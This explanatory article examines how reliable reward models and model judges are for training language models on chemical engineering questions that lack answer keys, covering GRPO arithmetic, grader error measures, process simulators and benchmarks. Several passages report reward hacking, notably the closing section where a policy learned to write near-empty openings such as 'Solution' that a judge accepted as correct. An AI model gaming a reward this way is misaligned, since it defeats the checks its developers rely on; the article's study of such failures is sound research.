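# Grading open-ended technical reasoning: how reliable are reward models where answers cannot be checked, as in chemical engineering?

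## How a model is rewarded, and what is missing without an answer key

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it after the model has learned to continue text. It produced much of the recent progress in getting these models to reason through long problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. In chemical engineering, answers often can't be checked this way. An engineer who has to stop a distillation column from flooding, or pick a solvent for an extraction, can usually defend more than one choice, and no program exists to grade it. A developer who wants to train a model on such questions needs another source of grades, and errors in those grades pass into the model.

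The model being trained, called the policy, receives a question and writes several answers. The answers differ because a language model draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from a probability distribution. A grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, then gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. The update shifts the policy's probabilities so that answers like the high-scoring ones come up more often. The reward is the update's only measure of quality, so training reinforces a wrong answer as much as a right one with the same score.

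People cannot do this grading by hand at the scale that training requires. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes a training run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million graded answers in total. Over that run, the model's success rate on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

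### One update, worked by hand

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the update rule behind that run, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes that estimate from the answers themselves. The policy writes $G$ answers to one question, the grader gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer receives an advantage:

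$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, which measures their spread. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that answer more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, with a stronger effect when the advantage is larger in magnitude. The rule also clips updates that would move the probabilities too far, and a penalty term keeps the policy close to an earlier copy of itself.

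If a model gives four answers to a question and only the first is right, a perfect grader assigns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If the grader mistakenly passes the second answer too, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are then both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training now reinforces the wrong second answer as strongly as the right one, whose advantage has fallen from 1.73 to 1.

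If the grader wrongly rejects the only right answer in the group, all four rewards are 0. Each reward then equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from the question. If the group has a second right answer that passes, the rejected one gets −0.58 and becomes less likely.

When rewards are only 0 or 1 and the grader accepts $k$ of the $G$ answers, the formula gives each accepted answer $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. A single accepted answer among four gets √3, the 1.73 above, and one among DeepSeek's sixteen gets √15, or 3.87. Mistaken acceptance can therefore do the most harm on hard questions, because if all sixteen answers are wrong and the grader accepts one, that answer gets the strongest reinforcement the formula can give. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) likewise conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

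This calculation keeps only how the answers in a group compare with each other. If a lenient grader adds 0.2 to every score, the advantages stay the same because the mean also rises by 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences, which matters once the grader gives scores between 0 and 1. Two answers with rewards of 0.55 and 0.50 get advantages of +1 and −1, just as rewards of 1 and 0 would, so a slight and possibly accidental preference affects training as much as a strong one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses a variant without the division, so the update keeps the reward's original scale.

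### Where the number comes from

The cheapest way to grade an answer is with a program. For math problems, the developer stores a reference answer (one that counts as correct), tells the policy to put its final result in a box, and has a program compare the two. For coding problems, a program runs the submitted code against test cases. A reward from such a mechanical check is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

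DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, on such checks plus a reward for putting the reasoning between prescribed tags. It deliberately avoided using neural networks to grade reasoning tasks, because it had seen models get higher scores from such graders without giving better answers (reward hacking) and wanted to avoid the expense of retraining the graders. An experiment in *Tulu 3* fits with that choice. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, training on the verifiable reward alone worked better than adding a learned score to it.

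Programs can check only some answers, though. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that 60.3% of real exam questions in mathematics had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. The share was 45.4% in a college-level set that spans dozens of subjects, including chemistry and civil engineering. These figures cover only exam questions, which examiners write to have an answer, so the share is presumably lower among the questions that engineers meet at work. Rule-based checkers also reject some right answers. For example, a program that compares strings of text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In figures that Gupta and Joshi collect, rule-based checkers accept on average 86 to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58% on general-science questions.

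An older source of rewards is a reward model, which developers train to score answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers collected people's preferences between outputs, trained a reward model to predict which output they would prefer, and then trained InstructGPT to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher.

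Most reward models of this kind rest on a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has about a 95% chance. Each training example pairs a chosen answer with a rejected answer to the same question. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice people made, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

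The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 express the same preference as scores of 102 and 101, so a single score doesn't show whether an answer is right. When both answers are wrong, the reward model still ranks one higher, and GRPO, which also uses differences within a group, reinforces the higher-ranked one. The labels record which answer people preferred, and on a question about reactor design, someone without the training may well prefer the more fluent answer.

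A preference-based reward can be good enough for everyday requests, where preference is close to what the developer wants. DeepSeek-AI used a preference-based reward model for general queries in the final R1. It trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model had compared each pair four times, with the order of the two answers assigned at random. But DeepSeek-AI used preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

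A model judge needs no preference data. It is a general language model prompted to grade an answer, and it can write out its reasons before it gives a verdict. Some judges receive only the question and the answer, while others also receive a reference answer. Su and colleagues argue that a reference makes the task easier, because judging without one is as hard as finding the first mistake in a solution. Their judge outputs 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch; in a softer version, the reward is a number between 0 and 1 taken from the probability of that output. A judge can also work from a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for that one question, each naming something a good answer should contain or avoid. Another option is an error list, a set of mistakes typical of the field that the judge looks for in any answer. The boundary between judges and reward models is loose. For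 example, Su and colleagues used 160,000 verdicts from a large judge to train a smaller model for the same job.

Several leading laboratories now rely on judges of this kind. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4's policy itself judges answers against rubrics, replacing the older score-only reward models, and Kimi K3 learns from a judge that writes a rubric and ranks candidate answers in a tournament. Neither developer reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right.

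### Grading the result or grading the steps

A grader can assess only the final result, or it can assess the reasoning trace, the written steps leading to that result. DeepSeek's mathematics checker assesses only the boxed final result. Plain GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a response, so if a model makes two errors that cancel and the boxed number is right, the update makes both errors more likely.

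Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that process reward models are motivated by cases where faulty reasoning leads to a correct answer. These models score each step, whereas outcome reward models estimate whether the final answer is right. Their training labels typically mark a step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Shao and colleagues built a version of GRPO that normalises the scores of all the steps in a group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the answer. If a solution's three steps have normalised scores of 1, 1 and −1, tokens in the first step get an advantage of +1, those in the second 0, and those in the third −1. This penalises the failed step while still giving the sound first step some credit.

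Training a model to score individual steps requires step labels, and people who can write them are expensive. Pan and colleagues describe the usual alternative. A solution is cut off after a given step, a model finishes it many times, and the share of attempts that reach the correct final answer becomes the label for that step. These labels are noisy because an attempt can reach the right answer by an invalid route. The method also requires someone who can recognise the correct final answer, as do outcome reward models, which learn from answers labelled right or wrong. Scoring steps instead of results therefore does not by itself remove the need for an answer key.

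### Telling a good grader from a lenient one

A grader can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, and common measures of accuracy weigh these errors differently. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two graders mark them.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | 60 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Grader that accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

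Recall is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, which is 60 of 80, or 75%, for the strict grader. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, 18 of 20 or 90%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, 60 of 62 or 97%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, 78 of 100 or 78%.

The other grader accepts every answer, so its accuracy equals the share of right answers in the batch. Here that is 80%, which is higher than the strict grader's accuracy, and with a policy that is right 95% of the time it would be 95%. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 80%. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, does not depend on the share of right answers. On this measure the strict grader scores 82.5% and the grader that accepts everything scores 50%, which is what random guessing would score.

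Balanced accuracy is also a better guide to how useful a grader is in training. A grader that accepts everything gives all the answers in a group the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. Gupta and Joshi give a general rule for a grader that errs at random, with one probability on right answers and another on wrong ones. The average gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer is then recall plus specificity minus 1, which they write as $J$. $J$ equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, so the strict grader keeps 65% of the ideal signal and the lenient one keeps none. They cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker had a recall of 89.6% and a specificity of 100%, and a language model doing the same job had 83.8% and 66.4%. By this formula, the checker keeps about 90% of the signal and the model about 50%. The formula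 does not cover errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

A grader's precision depends on how often the policy's answers are right, so it can change even when the grader does not. If the strict grader is given 1,000 answers to harder questions, and only 100 are right, then at the same recall and specificity it accepts 75 right answers and 90 wrong ones. Its precision falls from 97% to 45%, which means more than half of the answers it rewards are wrong. Precision measured on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to precision on hard ones.

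Calculating any of these numbers requires knowing which answers are right. In mathematics, the answer key provides that information as well as the reward. In much of chemical engineering, an expert has to judge each answer, and two experts may disagree. A developer without a key therefore has neither a ready-made grade nor an easy way to check how reliable a substitute is.

Researchers have proposed four ways to produce the grade: base it on a reference answer or a calculation where one is available, write criteria for each question, give the judge a list of known errors, or train better judges. Advocates of these methods disagree about whether a model judge can replace an expert, and whether its score is still meaningful after a policy has trained for thousands of steps to raise it.

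## What can and cannot be checked in a chemical engineering answer

An answer in chemical engineering usually mixes claims that a program can check with claims that only an engineer can judge. For example, a common industrial task is to purify a stream of 10% ethanol and 90% water by mass, roughly what fermentation yields, to 99.5% ethanol for blending into petrol. A full answer contains a mass balance, a physical model of the mixture, a choice of equipment, and some discussion of safety, cost and daily operation.

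### Four kinds of claim in one answer

The mass balance is easy to check with a few lines of code. Suppose the plant takes in 1,000 kg of the mixture an hour, containing 100 kg of ethanol, and recovers 99% of the ethanol. The product then contains 99 kg of ethanol an hour, and at 99.5% purity it weighs 99.5 kg, including 0.5 kg of water. The other 900.5 kg leaves the plant with 1 kg of ethanol in it. If an answer gives 105 kg of product an hour at the same purity, the code can reject it without modelling the distillation, because that much product would contain 104.5 kg of ethanol, more than the feed contains.

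The same code would accept an answer that takes the 99.5 kg from the top of one ordinary distillation column at atmospheric pressure. The masses add up, but the column can't work. Distillation relies on the vapour above a boiling mixture being richer in the more volatile component than the liquid is. Engineers express the difference as the relative volatility,

$$\alpha = \frac{y_E / y_W}{x_E / x_W}$$

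where $x_E$ and $x_W$ are the mole fractions of ethanol and water in the liquid, and $y_E$ and $y_W$ are those in the vapour. Each ideal stage of a column raises the ratio of ethanol to water by at most a factor of α. In a dilute mixture α is about 10, so the first stages achieve a lot. It falls as the ethanol content rises, and at about 95.6% ethanol by mass and a pressure of 1 atmosphere it reaches 1. The vapour and the liquid then have the same composition (an azeotrope), and further stages change nothing. A column fed with dilute ethanol can approach 95.6% at that pressure but can't pass it.

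A grader could apply this as a rule if it includes the pressure. The azeotrope shifts with pressure and disappears below roughly a tenth of an atmosphere, so a single column under deep vacuum could in principle reach 99.5%. Few engineers would build one, since it would need many stages and a chilled condenser, but a grader that rejected every single-column answer would be rejecting a design that is physically possible.

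Plants typically distil to about 94% and remove the remaining water by another method. In the example, the column delivers 105.3 kg an hour, of which 6.3 kg is water, and the next step must remove 5.8 kg of that water. Extractive distillation does this in a second column with a solvent such as ethylene glycol, which holds the water back while nearly dry ethanol leaves at the top. A third column recovers the solvent. Molecular sieves are beds of a porous mineral whose openings, about 3 ångströms wide, let in water molecules but not the larger ethanol molecules. The plant alternates between two beds, drying ethanol in one while driving the water out of the other. In pervaporation, the liquid flows along a membrane that passes water much more readily than ethanol, and a vacuum on the far side draws the water off as vapour.

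All three methods can deliver 99.5%. The best one depends on facts the question omits, such as plant size, the price of steam and whether the buyer tolerates traces of glycol. A grader that works from a single reference answer can therefore reject sound designs. Suppose the reference names molecular sieves, and a policy writes four answers: molecular sieves, extractive distillation, pervaporation and the single atmospheric column. A strict comparison gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so GRPO discourages extractive distillation and pervaporation exactly as much as the single column, which is impossible. A grader that accepted every workable design would give 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages would be +0.58 for each sound design and −1.73 for the single column.

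An engineer choosing among workable designs also has to consider safety, cost and operability. Ethanol vapour can ignite in air at concentrations of a few per cent. Glycol is toxic, which matters more if some of the product goes to a drug manufacturer than if all of it is used as fuel. Liquid water can damage a sieve bed, so an engineer would ask what happens to the bed when the column upstream runs badly. A program can do some of the calculations, such as multiplying steam use by a steam price. But someone has to choose that price, estimate how long a membrane will last and decide how much extra reliability is worth, and competent engineers can disagree on each.

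### What a converged simulation establishes

Engineers usually test the physical part of a design in a process simulator such as Aspen Plus. The user enters a flowsheet (a diagram of the units and the streams that connect them), the composition of the feeds and the settings of each unit. For each stage of a column, the simulator solves equations requiring that mass in equals mass out, energy in equals energy out, and vapour and liquid are in equilibrium. Where a stream returns to an earlier unit, the simulator starts with an estimate of the stream's composition and recalculates the loop until the estimate and the result agree. The simulation has converged when the remaining errors in the equations fall below a set tolerance.

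A converged simulation therefore rules out the answer with 105 kg of product. Whether it rules out the single column depends on the property method, the set of formulas that the user selects to describe how the mixture behaves. At low pressure the relative volatility is

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma_E P_E}{\gamma_W P_W}$$

Here $P_E$ and $P_W$ are the vapour pressures of pure ethanol and pure water, and the activity coefficients $\gamma_E$ and $\gamma_W$ correct for the way unlike molecules interact. At 78.2 °C, where the azeotrope boils, the vapour pressures are about 101 and 44 kilopascals. A property method that treats the mixture as ideal sets both coefficients to 1, which gives an α of 2.3. In the real mixture at the azeotrope, $\gamma_E$ is close to 1 but $\gamma_W$ is about 2.3, which cancels the difference in vapour pressure and makes α equal to 1.

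With the ideal method, the simulated mixture has no azeotrope. Purifying ethanol from 94% to 99.5% by mass means raising the number of ethanol molecules per water molecule from 6.1 to 78, a factor of 12.7. Three ideal stages that each multiply this ratio by 2.3 give a factor of 12.2, so in the simulation little more than three extra stages would be enough when the column returns all its condensed vapour. The simulation would converge, and its mass and energy balances would close. Methods with coefficients fitted to measurements reproduce the azeotrope, and any engineer who works with ethanol would know to use one.

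The risk is greater with mixtures that fewer people know by heart. *Text-to-flowsheet* (Laub, Bosetti and Bardow, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model turns a written process description into a flowsheet and other software turns the flowsheet into an Aspen Plus simulation. One description, of aniline production from phenol, stated that phenol and aniline form an azeotrope and that the plant recycles this mixture. The simulation converged, so a grader that checked only convergence would have passed it, but the aniline product still contained a significant amount of phenol. When the researchers examined the simulated behaviour of the two substances at 80 kilopascals, they couldn't find the azeotrope. Their property method, PC-SAFT, didn't match reality for this pair, which they suggest may explain the impure product. They noticed the mismatch because the source text mentioned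 the azeotrope.

A simulation can also converge because its models have been simplified. When a rigorous model of a unit fails to converge or to do its job, the ETH pipeline replaces it with a simpler one, and the simplest models always converge. A distillation column can end up as a block that splits the components as instructed, without modelling how the separation happens. Laub and colleagues note that such blocks severely underestimate the energy required. In their simulation of an acetic acid plant, two of the five recycle streams stayed open because no version with more of them closed would converge. Some separators became splitting blocks because the simulated reactor hadn't produced the by-products they were meant to remove. The simulation converged without error even though the language model had also left out one vessel and connected the catalyst recycle to the wrong column.

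The pipeline records every simplification so that an engineer can see what to check. It also prevents the optimiser that tunes each unit from choosing the model, because the optimiser could otherwise lower the apparent energy demand by switching to a cruder one. A developer who used a simulator as a training reward would need a similar safeguard to stop the policy from raising its reward in the same way.

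A simulator checks whether a design is consistent with a stated set of equations. Those equations must be compared with measured data separately, and for many mixtures a program could do part of this using tables of known azeotropes. Deciding whether the simulation includes the right by-products, impurities and start-up conditions is harder to automate, because leaving something out of the model produces no error.

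### How far engineers differ on the same text

The ethanol question leaves the choice of process open, so disagreement is unsurprising, but engineers also differ when a text describes an existing process. To evaluate their pipeline, Laub and colleagues took 30 process descriptions from an encyclopedia of industrial chemistry and an industry yearbook. They collected 101 flowsheets, between three and four per process on average, from 50 chemical engineering experts, most of them volunteers at a 2025 conference in Frankfurt. Each expert received a description, a list of standard unit types and 15 minutes, with instructions to prioritize correct connections over complete chemical detail.

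The researchers compared flowsheets in two ways. For both, a flowsheet is a graph whose nodes are the units, feeds and products, and whose edges are the streams between them. Evolutionary similarity counts the changes needed to give one flowsheet the same numbers of units and streams as the other, where a change adds a unit, deletes one or merges streams at the plant boundary. In their supplement, Laub and colleagues define it as

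$$S_{evol} = 1 - \frac{d}{|V_1| + |V_2|}$$

where $d$ is the number of changes, averaged over the two directions, and $|V_1|$ and $|V_2|$ are the numbers of nodes. Two flowsheets with 20 nodes each that are eight changes apart score 1 − 8/40, or 0.8. This measure ignores the order in which the units are connected.

Weisfeiler–Lehman similarity takes the connections into account. Every node starts with its unit type as a label. The method then combines each node's label with those of its neighbours and does this three times, so that a label comes to describe a widening neighbourhood. The score compares how often each label occurs in the two flowsheets $G_1$ and $G_2$:

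$$S_{WL} = \frac{k(G_1,G_2)}{\sqrt{k(G_1,G_1)\,k(G_2,G_2)}}$$

To get $k$, one multiplies the two counts for each label and adds up the products.

The two scores can differ widely even for small flowsheets. Suppose that in one flowsheet a feed passes through a pump, then a heater, then a column with two products, and that in the other the heater comes before the pump. The evolutionary score is 1, because the units are the same. For the other score, the original labels add 8 to $k(G_1,G_2)$. After one round of relabelling only the two products still match, which adds 4, and after that nothing matches. If upstream and downstream neighbours count alike, each flowsheet compared with itself gives 32, so the score is 12/32, or 0.375. Neither score measures whether a design is good, so neither reflects an engineer's preference for putting the pump first, since hot liquid can boil inside a pump.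 Even with that preference, the engineer would probably rate the flowsheets' similarity above 0.375.

The researchers interpreted the scores against a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the median similarity between the language model's flowsheet and 10,000 random graphs generated for each process, with node counts and edge densities in the range of the experts' drawings. A score near the floor would mean that the model had done no better than connecting units at random. The ceiling was the similarity between different experts' drawings, which rarely exceeded 80%, according to Laub and colleagues.

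Some of the differences are substantive. For a process that makes dimethylamine, all the experts drew the one reactor and four distillation columns described in the text, but they disagreed about how many recycle streams there were and where they went. For a dichloromethane process, the text described separating four components by distillation but didn't give the number of columns. One expert worked out that this takes three columns and drew them, while another drew extra product streams leaving a column. When the text was vague, experts often used placeholders. Their drawings averaged 0.47 units of unknown type and 0.76 unspecified separations, compared with 0.13 and 0.33 in the language model's flowsheets. If the reference gives a definite type for every unit, matching against it counts these placeholders as differences, even where the text doesn't specify the unit.

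The model's flowsheets scored above the random floor, and for most processes their median similarity to the experts' drawings fell within the range found among the experts' own drawings. The researchers conclude that the two groups are practically indistinguishable, but their statistical test could hardly have detected a difference for any one process. With three expert drawings and one from the model, the model's drawing would rank last by chance one time in four. The researchers acknowledge that they would need more drawings to settle individual cases.

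These results are evidence against using any single flowsheet as the reference answer. If one expert's drawing were the reference and the pass mark were 80%, most of the other experts would fail. Laub and colleagues avoid this by treating the spread among experts as the target, which is a better standard but still rejects some good work. For a process that makes aniline from nitrobenzene, the model added a settler to separate water from crude aniline. The text didn't mention one, but the two liquids do separate into layers, and the researchers judge the flowsheet valid. Its Weisfeiler–Lehman score was still below the experts' range. A wider set of references would reduce such errors but require more expert time. An open design question would need an even wider set, because these 30 texts already specified the main design choices.

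### What existing tests score

Researchers have built several tests of language models for chemical engineering, and for each they had to decide what to compare answers with. *From lab to fab* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChemEBench, a set of 2,835 questions written alongside a specialised model, ChemELLM. *PSE-Bench* (Sukpancharoen and Srinophakun, 2026) presented 200 open-ended questions on process systems engineering, which covers modelling, optimising and designing whole plants. *CEPROAGENTS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of cooperating language models on CeProBench, which has six types of task, ranging from extracting facts to tuning simulated plants.

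| | Mass balance and other arithmetic | Physical model | Design choice | Safety, cost and operability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemEBench | 180 calculations with standard answers | Knowledge questions only | Short answers, each with one standard answer | Knowledge questions on safety and economics |
| PSE-Bench | No separate term in the score | No separate term in the score | Seven expected elements and similarity to a reference text | Questions on hazard analysis, with the same scoring |
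| CeProBench | Balances inside the simulator | 20 Aspen Plus cases with fixed flowsheets | 30 written descriptions to turn into flowsheets | Operating cost, but no safety score |

In ChemEBench, 62% of the questions have a fixed answer (820 multiple-choice, 545 true-or-false and 405 fill-in-the-blank). A language model grades the remaining 885 short answers and 180 calculations by comparing each response with a human-written answer and giving it a score between 0 and 1. The benchmark covers safety and economics only in a limited form. Its questions on regulations, personnel safety and equipment safety are all multiple-choice, so they can test whether a model knows a rule about flammable vapour but not whether it would notice that an ethanol plant it designed breaks the rule.

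The data used to train ChemELLM had a similar bias. Zhou and colleagues had language models score candidate question-and-answer pairs on four criteria, including whether the question had a unique and objective answer, and kept only pairs that several models gave top marks. The filter is a reasonable way to remove bad data, but it also removes questions like the choice between sieves and glycol, where a good engineer would give more than one answer.

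PSE-Bench does ask open questions, including some on HAZOP, a procedure in which a team works through a plant and asks what would follow if each flow, temperature or pressure went wrong. Five model judges score every response against seven elements that a good answer should contain. The published formula combines the result with measures of similarity to a reference text:

$$\text{Score} = 0.15\,R_1 + 0.15\,R_L + 0.20\,C + 0.50\,E$$

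$R_1$ is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. $R_L$ is ROUGE-L, based on the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. $C$ is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, and $E$ is the share of elements present. Half the score therefore depends on how closely the answer resembles a single reference text.

Similarity to the reference answer is a poor guide to engineering content. The sentences "A single column can reach 99.5% ethanol at 1 atmosphere" and "A single column cannot reach 99.5% ethanol at 1 atmosphere" contradict each other but share nine of their ten words. The weighting can also rank a response above one that contains more of the elements the judges were looking for. For example, a response that contains three of the seven elements but follows the reference closely, with similarity values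 of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, would score 0.56. A response that contains five elements but proposes pervaporation where the reference has molecular sieves, and has similarity values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, would score 0.50.

Sukpancharoen and Srinophakun report that the five language models they tested kept the same ranking under every alternative scoring scheme, so the text-similarity terms did no visible harm when comparing models over 200 questions. Reinforcement learning, however, depends on the order of several answers to one question, and an average over many questions can hide errors in that order. Across responses, the AI scores had a rank correlation of 0.416 with human scores, where 1 would mean identical order.

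CeProBench comes closest to testing the physics, and it separately scores qualities that PSE-Bench combines. In one task, models answer 243 expert-level questions, some of them about choosing a separation method. A model judge receives the question, the answer and a reference, then scores correctness, rationality, clarity and completeness independently. Every model scored near 96 for clarity, but the best correctness score was 78.8, from Gemini 3.0 Pro, and GPT-5.0 scored 12.5 points lower. Clarity scores alone could not distinguish these models. Averaging the four scores would also hide much of the difference, since a 12.5-point gap in correctness moves the average by only about 3 points. The correctness score also comes from a model, so its value depends on how well such judges agree with experts.

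Other tasks in CeProBench score the structure of a flowsheet. In one, Yang and colleagues hide a unit in a diagram and ask models to identify it. The best model named the original unit on its first try in 40.6% of cases and within five tries in 68.1%. Allowing several tries partly makes up for having only one reference answer, but a different unit that would work equally well still counts as wrong.

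In the design task, models turn 30 written process descriptions into flowsheets. The scoring separates designs that only have legal connections from those that also meet engineering requirements. The best system produced a fully correct flowsheet in 63% of cases, a legal but faulty one in 17% and an invalid one in 20%. The single ethanol column would count as legal but faulty, because its connections are legal. But the descriptions summarise representative industrial processes, so the task tests how well models translate a description into a flowsheet more than how well they choose among alternatives.

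For the 20 simulation cases, Yang and colleagues keep the flowsheet fixed and let the system adjust settings such as reactor temperature and the number of stages in a column. Aspen Plus then calculates yield, purity and operating cost. This checks the settings mechanically against a physical model, within the limits of the property method in each file. The overall score is the improvement in yield times the improvement in purity, divided by the ratio of the new cost to the old one. That ratio is meaningless when the cost changes sign, as in one case where the reported costs ran from −150 to 100.

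The formula also contains a judgement about what matters. In a case that produces methyl methacrylate, a raw material for acrylic plastics, one system reached 71.9 kilomoles an hour at an operating cost of $0.313 an hour, and another reached 67.3 kilomoles at $0.271. Yang and colleagues call the second result superior, and its ratio of yield to cost is about 8% higher. But the first plant makes roughly 460 kg more product every hour for an extra four cents, so an owner would choose it unless the reported cost omits most of what the plant spends.

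## The case for tying the reward to a reference answer or a calculation

Supporters of this view would train only on questions where the grader can compare an answer with an independent reference, such as an expert's answer, a calculated number or a simulation result. They accept that this excludes some questions, because it makes grading simple enough for a program or a small model and lets experts spend their time writing good reference answers.

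DeepSeek-AI took a strict version of this position in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). It did not use learned graders to score either individual steps or final answers on reasoning tasks, because it feared reward hacking.

Pan and colleagues give a reason why learned graders are vulnerable. As training changes the policy's answers, a reward model trained on a fixed set of answers has to score text that looks less and less like its training data. Small changes in wording also produce sequences absent from that data, which may be why rephrasing an answer can shift its score. A program that reads only the number in the box avoids both problems.

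DeepSeek-AI's other reason was the cost of retraining. Its helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as R1, so keeping such a grader up to date would have meant repeatedly training a second very large model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of training R1 at only $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from.

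A calculated reward can still measure the wrong thing. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. A program can compute this share exactly, but rewarding it slightly lowered the model's performance. DeepSeek-AI kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

Supporters can also hope that skills learned on checkable questions carry over to questions that can't be checked. R1-Zero was rewarded only on mathematics, code and logic, yet it also did well on graduate-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry. But those problems also have fixed answers, so the result is weak evidence that a model would get better at choosing between molecular sieves and glycol.

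### Comparing an answer with a reference

Suppose a policy writes two pages on why a single column at atmospheric pressure can't deliver 99.5% ethanol, and concludes that the mixture has an azeotrope at 95.6%. A judge given the reference "azeotrope at about 95.6% ethanol by mass" only has to recognise that the conclusion means the same thing, which takes hardly any knowledge of distillation. Without the reference, the judge would have to follow the thermodynamics and look for a mistake.

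Su and colleagues tested this idea on 638,000 college-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects and 773,000 school mathematics questions. Domain experts had written the college-level questions and their answers. These questions were multiple-choice, so the researchers removed the wrong options and kept the right one as the reference for a free-form answer. The references for the mathematics questions were often untidy, with explanations mixed in. In the test set they averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on school level, compared with one word in GSM8K.

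The researchers then trained a verifier, a small 7B model that only compares answers with references. To produce its training data, they trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 40,000 of the questions, and it wrote four answers to each. Qwen2.5-72B, a judge about ten times the policy's size, graded the answers. The grading prompt contained the question, the reference and only the last step of the answer, and instructed the judge to reject anything unclear. The verifier was trained on these verdicts. Because the policy improved during training, the data included weak answers, strong answers and formatting mistakes, similar to what a grader would see in a real training run.

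In the soft version of the score, the reward depends on the probability $p$ that the verifier gives to its output of 1 or 0:

$$r = \begin{cases} p(1) & \text{if the output is } 1 \\ 1 - p(0) & \text{if the output is } 0 \end{cases}$$

An uncertain verdict from the verifier affects the reward less than a confident one. If the verifier assigns a probability of 0.7 to a match and outputs 1, the reward is 0.7. If it assigns 0.6 to a mismatch and outputs 0, the reward is 0.4.

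To see whether judges agree when they have a reference, the researchers compared Qwen2.5-72B with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 on the college-level questions. If each judge accepts 30% of answers, they would agree on 58% by chance, so a kappa of 0.88 means they agree on about 95%.

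Two models can agree and both be wrong, so comparing a model's verdicts with people's is more informative. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 500 answers from five datasets, three of them in mathematics. With a reference answer available, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.90 with the human verdicts, and the verifier from Su and colleagues had 0.91. The human graders were the researchers themselves, all with a doctoral-level background in computer science or statistics. That background is enough to compare an answer with a key, but not to spot a key that is wrong about chemistry.

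Training with the verifier also raised accuracy. On the college-level questions, the policy scored 15.0% before training and 24.2% after training with a simple rule that checked whether the reference text appeared in the answer. Training with the verifier raised the score to 27.3% with hard verdicts and 31.2% with soft scores. The advantage of soft scores was smaller with a second training algorithm (30.0% against 28.1%) and disappeared with a third. In another experiment, increasing the training data from 20,000 to 100,000 questions lowered accuracy under the rule from 26.2% to 16.9% but raised it under the verifier from 30.8% to 35.0%.

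There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. The rule-based reward was a weak baseline because it rejects correct answers worded differently from the reference. Also, the accuracy figures come from grading by Qwen2.5-72B, which was the verifier's teacher model, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's grading quirks would also have scored higher on the test.

### Near-empty answers that judges accepted

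When Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge in a training run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct even though it was given the reference answer.

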